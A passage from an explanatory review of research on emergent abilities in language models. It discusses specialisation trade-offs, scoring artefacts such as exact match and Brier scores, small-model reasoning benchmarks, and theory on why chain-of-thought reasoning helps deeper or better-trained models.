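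A score of exactly zero more likely means that the specialised models had stopped giving answers in a form the scoring recognised than that they had lost all ability to reason. Some BIG-Bench Hard tasks ask for a yes or a no, so a model that only guessed would still get many questions right.

The timing also fits poorly with a trade between tasks. FlanT5 with 3 billion parameters lost its entire chain-of-thought score on BIG-Bench Hard within the first 10,000 training examples, but its arithmetic kept improving until about 90,000. If word-problem reasoning were taking capacity from other tasks, one would expect the loss to keep pace with the gain. The largest model's score also fell just as far as the smallest's, even though it has 44 times as many parameters.

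Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, had already seen a similar collapse and traced much of it to format. They fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter relative of T5, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were also "True" or "False", even when the prompt included an example trivia question with its answer.

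They then shuffled the labels in the training data, so that the model could learn only the format, and compared the resulting parameter changes with those from the real data. At the start of training, the two datasets moved the parameters in almost the same direction. By step 400, the changes had little in common, because the model had learned the format first and the task afterwards.

Wang and colleagues therefore kept the model fixed at first and trained only a short string of artificial tokens placed before the input, which learned the format. They then trained the model with the string attached, and removed the string for other tasks. The model learned the new task about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning and kept far more of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Its size had not changed, so limited capacity can't be why ordinary fine-tuning damaged that ability so much.

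Fu and colleagues found something similar when they varied the format of their own training data but kept the model and subject the same. Training FlanT5 on questions preceded by solved examples improved its answers both with and without examples in the prompt, while training it on questions alone gradually destroyed its ability to use examples.

One result favours the capacity explanation. When asked for answers without written steps, the largest specialised model kept 41% of its original score on BIG-Bench Hard, while the smaller ones kept 8% to 21%. The largest model may have had room for both old and new skills, or it may have changed less during training.

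### How limited capacity could produce a threshold

Fu and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't explain why a score should stay at zero and then climb as models get larger. A small model that spreads its capacity over many tasks could just be somewhat worse at all of them, in which case scores would rise gradually with model size.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, offer a reason. Training reduces the average loss over all the text, so an ideal learner puts each unit of capacity where it reduces that average most. Suppose a share r of the text requires some special knowledge and the rest is ordinary. In simplified form, if the loss on ordinary text falls with capacity M as A · M^(−α), then spending one more unit on ordinary text lowers the average by (1 − r) · α · A · M^(−α−1). This gain shrinks as the model grows. A unit spent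 on the special material lowers the average by r · c, where c is constant. The special material is worth learning only if

r · c > (1 − r) · α · A · M^(−α−1)

Below a certain size, the model does best by using all its capacity for ordinary text, so it learns none of the special material. Above that size, all additional capacity goes to the special material until the model has learned it. Raising r lowers the threshold, and specialisation amounts to setting r close to 1.

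To test this, Gu and colleagues mixed short biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each mixing ratio, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then rose quickly to above 60%. More training did not help models below that size. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after training on each one about 3,000 times.

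They found the same pattern when the special material was a calculation, the slope of a line through two points. The coordinates were random whole numbers from 0 to 99. This allows nearly 100 million different questions, so the models presumably had to learn the method.

This is the best support for a capacity explanation of thresholds, though the task is quite different from chain-of-thought reasoning. Each invented birthday has to be stored separately, while a method for solving word problems can be learned once and reused. The biographies also made up 10% to 40% of the text, whereas worked arithmetic is surely much rarer in an ordinary web crawl. The theory also assumes that training finds the best allocation of capacity, but a real model might fail to learn a rare skill even when it has room for it.

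Another way to test capacity is to give a small model less to learn. Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, filtered a training corpus down to passages made up almost entirely of the 21,036 distinct words in a collection of speech to children. A model with 165 million parameters trained on this text averaged 64% on eight tests in similarly simple language, against 62% for a Pythia model with a billion parameters trained on ordinary text. Muckatira and colleagues concluded that simpler language lets a model match others six times its size.

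That conclusion rests heavily on a single test of whether one sentence follows from another. The small model scored 79% on it and Pythia 50%. Every score on the simplified version is a multiple of one-fourteenth, so it may have contained only 14 questions. Without this test, the averages are 62% for the small model and 63% for Pythia. The small model still beats the 410-million-parameter Pythia, so simplifying the language probably helped. But the eight tests cover grammar, sentiment and common sense, and none requires several steps of reasoning.

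Another result fits poorly with the idea that fine-tuning reallocates capacity. Snell and colleagues repeated their MMLU experiment with rank-1 fine-tuning, in which the change to each table of parameters must be the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, that means choosing 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The threshold moved about as far as with full fine-tuning. Such a small change seems more likely to redirect a model than to replace old abilities with a new one. Training only a string of artificial tokens, as in the first stage of Wang and colleagues' method, did not move the threshold at all. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or speeds up a change already under way.

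### What small models can do in 2026

Small models now reason far better than the 2023 results suggested. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a one-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch on 237 billion tokens, chosen mainly for their mathematical content. Before any post-training, the model solved 80.5% of GSM8K with eight solved examples in the prompt. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9% in 2022, and Fu and colleagues' specialised 11-billion-parameter model solved 27.1%. Lack of capacity is therefore very unlikely to explain the specialised model's low score.

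GSM8K has become too easy to separate good models, so developers use competition problems instead. Prignano and colleagues compared models on the 2026 AIME and on the Apex Shortlist, a harder set. The scores are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | Apex Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | 1 billion | 94.0 | 50.8 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 70.9 | 10.8 |
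| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 93.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 89.7 | 32.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | 69.4 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 90.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 91.7 | 52.1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 753 billion | 99.2 | 68.1 |

Training evidently matters more than size over much of this range, and older models show this even more clearly. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), several models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved none of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

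Limite is in many ways a larger version of Fu and colleagues' experiment. After pretraining, it was trained on 5.5 million solutions by its teacher, VibeThinker-3B, to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step. This distillation brought it to 81.7% on AIME 2026. Reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning, partly on solutions from larger models, raised its score to 94.0%, level with its teacher. Its narrowness also has a drawback. When a request has nothing to do with mathematics, Limite may answer a vaguely related mathematical problem instead.

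Its scores also depend on format. When the base model's prompt ended with a marker that opens a passage of reasoning, its GSM8K score fell from 80.5% to 46.1%, though the same marker improved its results on competition problems. Prignano and colleagues suspect that the solved examples, which they had written in the style of a different benchmark, were a poor fit for GSM8K.

VibeThinker-3B is the more serious challenge to Fu and colleagues' claim that small models "have to trade all generic abilities for one special ability", because it did well at mathematics, programming and following instructions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, started from a 3-billion-parameter coding model and trained it on mathematics, programming, science, conversation and following instructions. In their tests it scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion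 parameters. It also scored 80.2% on a programming benchmark and 93.4% on a test of following precise instructions.

It did score lower than DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 70.2% against 82.4%. Its predecessor with 1.5 billion parameters had scored only 46.7%, which *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) attributes to an inherent limit on how much general knowledge a small model can hold. Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning fits into few parameters because the same procedures work for many problems, whereas each fact takes up additional room. Their proposal keeps the idea of limited capacity but applies it more to knowledge than to reasoning.

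The evidence for this proposal is suggestive at best. In the same comparison, Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2% on GPQA-Diamond, and a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model scored 81.9%, almost matching DeepSeek. Some of VibeThinker's gap must therefore come from its training.

More parameters still help when the training method stays the same. *AgentMath* (2025) lists two Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.8% on AIME 2024, and the one with 7 billion scored 55.0%. The three Qwen3.5 models in the table above all score around 90% on AIME 2026, but on the Apex Shortlist the model with 27 billion parameters scores about 20 points higher than those with 4 billion and 9 billion, which are about equal.

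## Whether the jump is produced by the way ability is measured

The Qwen3.5 models show that the shape of a curve depends partly on the test. In April 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that it also depends heavily on how the test is scored. They argued that larger models may be only gradually better at a task than smaller ones, and that an unforgiving score can make this look like a jump.

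### How a gradual gain can look sudden

The argument begins with the scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. It might equal (c/N)^a, for example, where c and a are positive constants. Since that loss is −ln p, the probability p of the right token rises smoothly too:

p = exp(−(c/N)^a)

The next premise is about marking. Exact match gives a point only when the entire answer is right. If the answer has L tokens, and the model gets each of them right with probability p regardless of the others, its chance of a point is

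p^L = exp(−L · (c/N)^a)

Token edit distance is more lenient. It counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, which comes to about L · (1 − p) on average. The two scores behave very differently for an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
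| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

Raising the accuracy on each part of the answer from 0.5 to 0.8 eliminates, on average, three of the five mistakes but adds less than 11 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 eliminates half as many mistakes and adds 49 points.

The size of the test also matters. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of scoring zero on a test of 1,000 questions. Testers would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one right answer. The smallest accuracy above zero that a test can measure is one divided by the number of questions, which Schaeffer and colleagues call the test's resolution. They add that a rise can look more abrupt than it is when a graph includes few large models.

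The formula p^L gives the chance that a model gets all L tokens of an answer right if it gets each one right independently with probability p. Schaeffer et al. acknowledge that tokens are not really independent. In a sum, for example, a wrong carry in one column can make the next one wrong too. When mistakes cluster like this, the exact-match score is higher than p^L. If a model always got either every token right or none, a p of 0.5 would give an exact-match score of 50%, not the 0.1% that the formula predicts for a ten-token answer, and exact match would rise together with per-token accuracy. The formula therefore overstates how much exact-match scoring distorts the results when mistakes cluster.

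*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) calculates that when all L parts of an answer must be right, the scale at which success becomes visible grows by a factor of L^(1/a). With a = 0.5, a ten-token answer needs a model 100 times as large as a one-token answer does. On the logarithmic axis that these graphs normally use, the longer answer's curve has exactly the same shape, so it is no steeper, but it lies further to the right, which moves its flat part into the range of sizes that people test. This fits the thresholds that Wei and colleagues listed for GPT-3, which were 13 billion parameters for three-digit sums and 175 billion for sums with four or five digits, though longer sums also need more carrying.

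The premise most open to doubt is that the loss on the answer falls smoothly. Scaling laws describe only the average loss over all text, and the loss on sums could drop suddenly while that average falls smoothly. In that case p itself would jump, and the scoring method would not be the cause. Testing the premise requires measurements on the task itself.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

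Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered outsiders in March 2023, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Performance showed the familiar jump under exact match when the answers had four or five digits, but improved gradually when the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance. They also wrote many more questions to measure accuracy more finely, and found that every model scored above chance even on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

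This is good evidence that small models had some skill that the usual tests missed. It is weaker evidence of a smooth curve, because it comes from only four models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Testing so few sizes could hide a sudden rise, just as it could make a gradual one look sudden.

OpenAI's original results for GPT-3 included more model sizes, and the scores on two-digit addition allow a rough check of the measurement explanation. If every answer had three digits, the cube root of each score would give the success rate per digit. This assumption favours the measurement explanation, because many answers had only two digits. The resulting rates are 27% to 36% for the four smallest models, 49% with 6.7 billion parameters, 82% with 13 billion and 100% for the largest. The rise between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters is gentler than the original jump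 from 11.9% to 55.5%, but it is still 33 points for roughly double the size, so exact match accounts for only part of the jump.

Lenient marking can also reward a different skill from the one being tested. The sum of 1,234 and 5,678 is 6,912. A model that adds each column but never carries would answer 6,802. That answer has an edit distance of only two, although the model has not learned the part of addition that makes long sums hard. Edit distance can therefore improve smoothly even if the model's ability to carry improves suddenly.

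For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of a task and a model family, it should appear under any reasonable score. In BIG-Bench it appeared under at most 5 of 39 scores, according to an index that divides the total change by the typical change from one model size to the next. Using a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, they found that over 92% appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability.

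Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways. Emergence could therefore have appeared under other scores, which makes the 92% for those two informative. They also used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. With two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gives to the right option.

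Some curves would probably look emergent by chance, because there are so many combinations of task, score and model family. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures multiply to 88,000. Chance is still a concern at the smaller number, though it can't explain a jump that several families share.

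Jumps in multiple-choice grade need a different explanation from p^L, because the model gives only one answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of scale, while the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold. This produces a sudden jump on a single question. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and each can have its own threshold. The average will jump only if many questions pass their thresholds at around the same model size, and threshold scoring doesn't explain why they would.

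Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported emergence. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply. They also trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters improved gradually, but the ability appeared to emerge suddenly when a point required getting several characters right in a row.

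These experiments prove that the scoring method alone can create a jump, but they don't establish whether it created the jumps seen in language models. In publicity for the paper, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper more cautiously concludes that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, and adds that language models may still have emergent abilities.

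### When the sharp outcome is the one that matters

Wei and colleagues had anticipated much of this in 2022. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on correct answers fell as models grew, even among small models that still scored near chance. They still considered the scoring method "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues' results with multiple-choice grade partly answer that objection.

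Their other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a model starts getting word problems right because the steps it writes have become sound. Marking only the final answer may exaggerate how suddenly this happens, but it doesn't affect the quality of the steps, so their improvement still needs an explanation.

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei also defended exact match as the score that people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in giving it partial credit and thought any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Wei accepted that a smooth score would be very valuable if it could predict when exact match would rise, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Wei and colleagues had been unable to make such predictions from the loss of small models. In response to critics who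 blamed the logarithmic axis, Wei redrew one of the GPT-3 curves on a linear axis and found that the jump between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters remained.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, made a related argument in the Windows on Theory post on emergence, using the example of an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. If the heights of individual jumps have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, an athlete who averages 90 centimetres clears the hurdle about 2% of the time. This rises to 16% at an average of 95 centimetres, 84% at 105 and 98% at 110. The sharp rise still matters, even though height improves gradually, because the athlete has to clear the hurdle.

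Barak thinks that reasoning is often like this because a long chain of thought needs many steps to go right, and one mistake can ruin everything after it. On this view, the multiplication in p^L comes from the task itself, and more lenient scoring would not remove it. Barak adds that people often can't divide a hard task into simpler, predictable parts before they have solved it, so they may be able to predict a larger model's loss exactly without knowing which new problems it will solve.

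Individual models show the same gap between a smooth measure and a useful ability during training. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) compares the point when the log-probability of the right answer is halfway to its final value with the point when the model becomes accurate. The log-probability always reached its halfway point first, 3 to 15 times earlier, but the models then typically answered only 0% to 15% of questions correctly. The early rise in log-probability is therefore a real sign of progress, even though the model is still nearly useless to a user.

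### Counting very rare successes

Testers can detect whether small models succeed rarely, rather than never, by letting them try many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, using a method they call PassUntil. The model answers each question repeatedly until r answers pass, with r usually set to 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They stopped after about 100,000 attempts on any question, so the method can detect success rates of around one in 100,000.

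They agreed with Schaeffer and colleagues about resolution but not about switching to a smoother score, so they kept exact match and similar pass-or-fail scores. They thought a smooth curve for some other quantity does not explain why the score people care about rises suddenly.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and ordinary text. They expected the success rate P to follow the same formula as p^L above. Taking logarithms twice turns that formula into a straight line:

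ln(−ln P) = ln C − a · ln N

Here C is a constant that absorbs the length of the answer. Three tasks followed the line closely: writing programs, working out dates, and naming a film from a row of emoji, which other researchers had cited as an emergent ability. Hu and colleagues then fitted a curve to each question, using only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted how the largest model would do:

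| Task and training data | Predicted success | Actual success | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, code only | 5.99% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| Programming, code and text | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Dates, code and text | 0.35% | 0.35% | 1.7% |
| Films from emoji, code and text | 0.31% | 0.26% | 19% |

The well-known error of 0.05% was thus the best of four. Even the worst is impressive for a task on which an ordinary test might have shown only zeros. But every score in the table is below 6%, so the predictions show only that the seemingly flat part of the curve rises in a regular way. The same line might not hold at 50% or 90%, and Hu and colleagues list the lack of larger models as a limitation.

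Some tasks did not follow the line. Hu and colleagues tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model has to pick up a deliberately odd pattern from four examples. In five of them, performance improved faster and faster relative to the formula as models grew. In the other three, the smallest models failed even with 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to judge.

Hu and colleagues prove that having to get several steps right can't produce this acceleration if the success rate on each step follows the formula. The value of −ln P for the whole task is the sum of the values for its steps. At first, this sum falls quickly because the easy steps improve quickly. Once those are reliable, nearly all the remaining failures come from the slowest-improving step, so progress slows. They conclude that the multi-step explanation, which they attribute to Wei and Schaeffer among others, does not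 fit the accelerating tasks.

The proof counts against p^L only if a curve rises faster than the formula allows and improvement on the individual steps doesn't itself accelerate. The evidence for such curves is thin, with 20 questions per task. The formula can still explain jumps in long sums, because on an ordinary graph it already looks like a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

As an alternative, Hu and colleagues suggest that a model contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, for solving the same task. One might work fairly well in small models but improve slowly, while another starts out worse and improves faster. If performance depends on whichever is better, progress accelerates when the second overtakes the first. A curve based on two circuits fitted their results better than a single line did, but it has more constants to adjust. They call their check superficial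 because they did not look for the circuits inside the models.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, and these lucky answers hide any small gain. A later paper by some of the same researchers found that the Brier score, which had seemed to avoid this problem, is not enough to do so.

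Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced each step in calculating a multiple-choice score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The model first assigns a probability to the right answer among everything it could write. The tester then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Finally, the tester gives a point if the right option has the highest probability.

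For every question, the researchers calculated the correlation between training computation and the result at each stage of scoring. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage. When only the answer options were kept, the share fell to 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little further difference, but marking it right or wrong lowered the correlations again.

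Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right also depends on how much probability it gives each wrong option. Suppose it gives the right option a probability of 0.4. It will be right if the remaining 0.6 is divided evenly among three wrong options, but wrong if it all goes to one of them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models tend to give more probability to right and wrong options alike, presumably because they are better at recognising plausible answers. For example, the probability of the right option might rise from 0.02 to 0.04 while that of the strongest wrong option rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The larger model would then be twice as likely to write the right answer when not restricted to the options, but would get the multiple-choice question wrong where the smaller model got it right. Such changes don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift in probability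 affects the result only when an option is close to being the most probable.

This explains why people find multiple-choice scores hard to predict. It doesn't explain why a score should stay flat for a long time and then climb. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a reason for that. They tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks that show emergence, and marked each answer with a version of the Brier score,

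score = −(1 − q)²

where q is the probability of the right option after rescaling. They then sorted the questions by how well the models below the threshold had done on them. On hard questions, performance got worse with scale before it got better. On easy questions, it improved, got worse and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out at first, so the average stayed flat. It began to climb at about the point where the easy questions started improving for the second time.

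One of the hard questions shows how a somewhat larger model can do worse. It asks where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave only 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". A very weak model would answer at random, but a somewhat larger one can have learned enough physics to prefer the hot-to-cold answer without yet handling the negation, as a strong model would.

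Part of the pattern may come from sorting the questions by difficulty. If mid-sized models favoured some options more or less at random, the questions where they were lucky would end up in the easy groups and the unlucky ones in the hard groups. The groups' scores would then move apart and cancel out without any deeper cause. Shared mistakes, such as missing a negation, suggest that luck is not the only cause, but Wu and Lo's main comparison doesn't separate luck from other causes.

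Wu and Lo used the two trends to forecast the rise. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then averaged the two curves. On MMLU, this predicted the improvement, which the usual method of fitting a single S-shaped curve missed. However, they had located the threshold by looking at the finished graph and chose the type of curve after seeing the trends, neither of which would be possible in a real forecast.

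Their results also limit how much the measurement explanation can account for. With the continuous score, performance on Persian question answering improved smoothly, but performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply past the threshold.

### Which jumps the measurement explanation covers

The measurement explanation works best for long answers that must be entirely correct, such as four-digit sums. It explains why small models appear to score zero and why longer answers have higher thresholds. It also explains much of the flat part of other curves, since many apparent zeros were very low success rates. It works less well for short answers and multiple-choice tests, where there must be another reason that many questions become solvable at about the same model size.

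Better measurement has not made most abilities predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that a careful choice of score reduces irregularities in improvement without eliminating them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, accepts that measurement explains some reported jumps but not all, because some persist on continuous scores.

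*CurveShift* (2026) found a similarly mixed result for AI agents. Newer agents seemed to improve most on harder tasks, but a general improvement across all tasks could explain most of this pattern, since easy tasks leave little room for gains. After accounting for that, there was still an extra gain on hard tasks of about 0.40 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to 60%.

Chain of thought is the hardest case for the measurement explanation. Writing out the steps halved the GSM8K score of the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA model and more than doubled that of the 137-billion-parameter model, although the testers marked the final answer in the same way with and without the steps. A strict score can't explain why the same technique harmed one model and helped another, though it could have pushed all the small models' results towards zero and made the differences hard to see.

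## Sequential steps and why written reasoning helps only some models

One explanation Wei and colleagues offered for emergence is that a problem requiring l sequential steps might need a model with about l layers. Larger models usually have more layers, so a threshold in size could be a threshold in depth. A model can compensate for having too few layers by writing down its intermediate results, which is one explanation of why chain of thought works. This implies that the models with the fewest layers should gain the most from written steps, but on GSM8K those were the models whose scores fell.

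### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Each layer of a transformer processes all the tokens at once, but it can use only what the layers below it have computed. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence before it produces the next token. Wider layers let the model do more in each step without adding steps.

Suppose someone asks a model which country Alice's employer has its headquarters in. The model has to find the company, then the city, then the country, and each lookup needs the previous result. A model with too few layers runs out of them before it reaches the country. If it writes down the company's name first, the name becomes part of the text, and the model can start looking up the city from its first layer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down your working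 in a hard maths problem. Fifty passes through a 12-layer network allow up to 600 layers of computation in sequence, but only the results the model writes down get from the top of the network back to the bottom.

One layer per step is too strict as a general rule, because some sequences have shortcuts. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven additions, but a network can add them in pairs and finish in three rounds. It also isn't obvious that GSM8K needs great depth. Its problems take two to eight steps, yet the smallest PaLM model, which had 32 layers, got only 4.9% of them right when it answered directly. But a single step in a word problem probably takes several layers, since the model has to interpret a sentence, pick an operation and carry it out.

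### What the theorems prove

Several groups have formalized this intuition in theorems about how a problem's difficulty grows with its input length, n, when the number of layers is fixed.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, assumed log precision, which means that the number of digits in each of the network's internal values grows only with the logarithm of the input length n. How much the model gains depends on how many tokens it may write before answering. Writing about log n tokens adds little. Writing about n tokens lets it follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as tracking a ball under one of several cups through a long series of swaps. If the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial such as n² or n³, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial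 time, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes in its review of this work. The positive results assume a slightly generalised way of rescaling values between layers. The claim that a model can't follow all fixed-state processes without written steps also rests on an unproved conjecture that most theorists believe.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) assumed finite precision, a stricter condition under which the number of digits stays fixed however long the input gets. Even then, written steps let a transformer with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers. In their construction, T written steps can simulate any logic circuit with T gates.

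Guhao Feng and colleagues (2023) studied two tasks closer to school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. If the model uses log precision and a similar unproved conjecture holds, a model with a bounded number of layers would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n to give the answers directly. A model of constant size can solve both tasks by writing out the working in ordinary notation. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Explicit CoT Training*, summarise the reason as an increase in effective depth, because each output goes back in as input.

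An experiment in the original chain-of-thought paper fits this account. Instead of reasoning steps, the models wrote a row of dots as long as the equation they needed, and they did about as well as with answer-only prompting. The dots gave them more tokens to compute over, but a dot can't carry a result from one pass to the next. But extra sequential work can't be the whole benefit of worked examples. Wei and colleagues mention that large models also improved when the examples in the prompt explained each answer after giving it, which was too late to help the model calculate anything.

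These theorems are about what some setting of the parameters could do. They don't guarantee that training on ordinary text will find that setting. They are also about inputs that keep getting longer, whereas a GSM8K problem is a short paragraph.

### Stepping between facts that appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) looked to the training data to explain why written steps help. Text tends to mention things together when they are closely related. A page about a village may name its river, and a page about the river may name the sea it flows into, but few pages mention both the village and the sea. The model therefore learns each link but gets little practice combining them. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes written reasoning, under this theory, as a route through a network of related meanings from the question to the answer.

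Working through an intermediate step can make a model's guesses much more accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each true half the time. A agrees with B 90% of the time, B agrees with C 90% of the time, and A affects C only through B. A model that has never seen A and C together can do no better than 50% when it guesses C directly from A. If it works out B first, its chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, the best possible accuracy for predicting C from A. Prystawski and colleagues proved that a gap of this kind exists for variables in a simple chain.

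To test the idea on more complicated arrangements, they trained a transformer on samples from Bayes nets, artificial systems of variables in which each variable directly influences only some of the others. Each sample included only some of the variables. They then asked the model to estimate the probability of one variable given another that had never appeared with it. Generating intermediate variables first improved the estimates only if the training samples had grouped variables that strongly influenced each other. Training on these local samples and generating intermediate steps also required much less data than training on all the variables at once.

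Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, got a starker contrast with invented facts. They gave a 12-layer network all the single facts about 1,000 entities, such as where someone works, but set it combined questions about only 90% of them. The test consisted of combined questions about the other 10%. One copy of the network learned to give just the answer, and another learned to write the steps first. These are their scores in percent, with partial credit for sorting:

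| Task | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Following two links | 0 | 100 |
| Sorting three items | 18 | 92 |
| Sorting four items | 4 | 83 |
| Finding the highest or lowest of three | 91 | 96 |
| Finding the one item that meets two conditions | 0 | 1 |

The network's score of zero on following two links is more likely due to where it stores its facts than to a lack of depth, since twelve layers are surely enough for two lookups. To follow both links without writing out the first result, the network needs the second fact in its later layers, after the first lookup has finished. It saw the facts about the test entities only one at a time, so nothing in its training led it to store them there. Once it has written the first result, it can look up the second fact where it usually stores facts.

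Yao and colleagues found the same thing with two-link questions. Without written reasoning, their eight-layer network showed no sign of handling the held-out facts after millions of training steps. With written reasoning, networks of two, four and eight layers all learned to handle them, and the larger ones learned sooner. But training on two-link questions didn't enable a network to answer three-link questions unless the researchers split each one into two overlapping two-link questions.

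### When written steps overtake a direct answer

A two-layer network can benefit from writing out its steps, and LaMDA with 8 billion parameters could not, but the small networks had trained on exactly the kind of steps they had to write. The LaMDA family shows a similar contrast. Wei and colleagues note that the 40-million-parameter version, which gained from writing out eight-digit additions, had first trained on the written-out steps. The 8-billion-parameter version was given only eight worked word problems, in its prompt. Word problems are harder than additions, but a small model can clearly use written steps if it can write good ones.

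That makes the reliability of each step the thing to look at. Steps multiply in the same way as the tokens of a long sum. Five steps that are each right 60% of the time all come out right only 8% of the time, while at 95% each they do so 77% of the time. Suppose the model could guess the answer directly 10% of the time. Writing out the steps would then hurt it slightly in the first case and help it enormously in the second. If there are n steps, each right with probability r, and a direct answer is right with probability d, written steps win when

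r > d^(1/n)

If d is 10%, each step must be right 63% of the time in a five-step problem and 75% of the time in an eight-step one.

A direct guess succeeds more often than one might expect because many answers are small whole numbers, and a model can combine the numbers in the question in a likely way. A model that has written down a wrong intermediate result tends to build on it, and so loses the chance of a lucky guess. The chain-of-thought paper gives another reason for the low scores, which is that small models often repeated themselves or reasoned without reaching a conclusion, and so never gave an answer that the testers could read.

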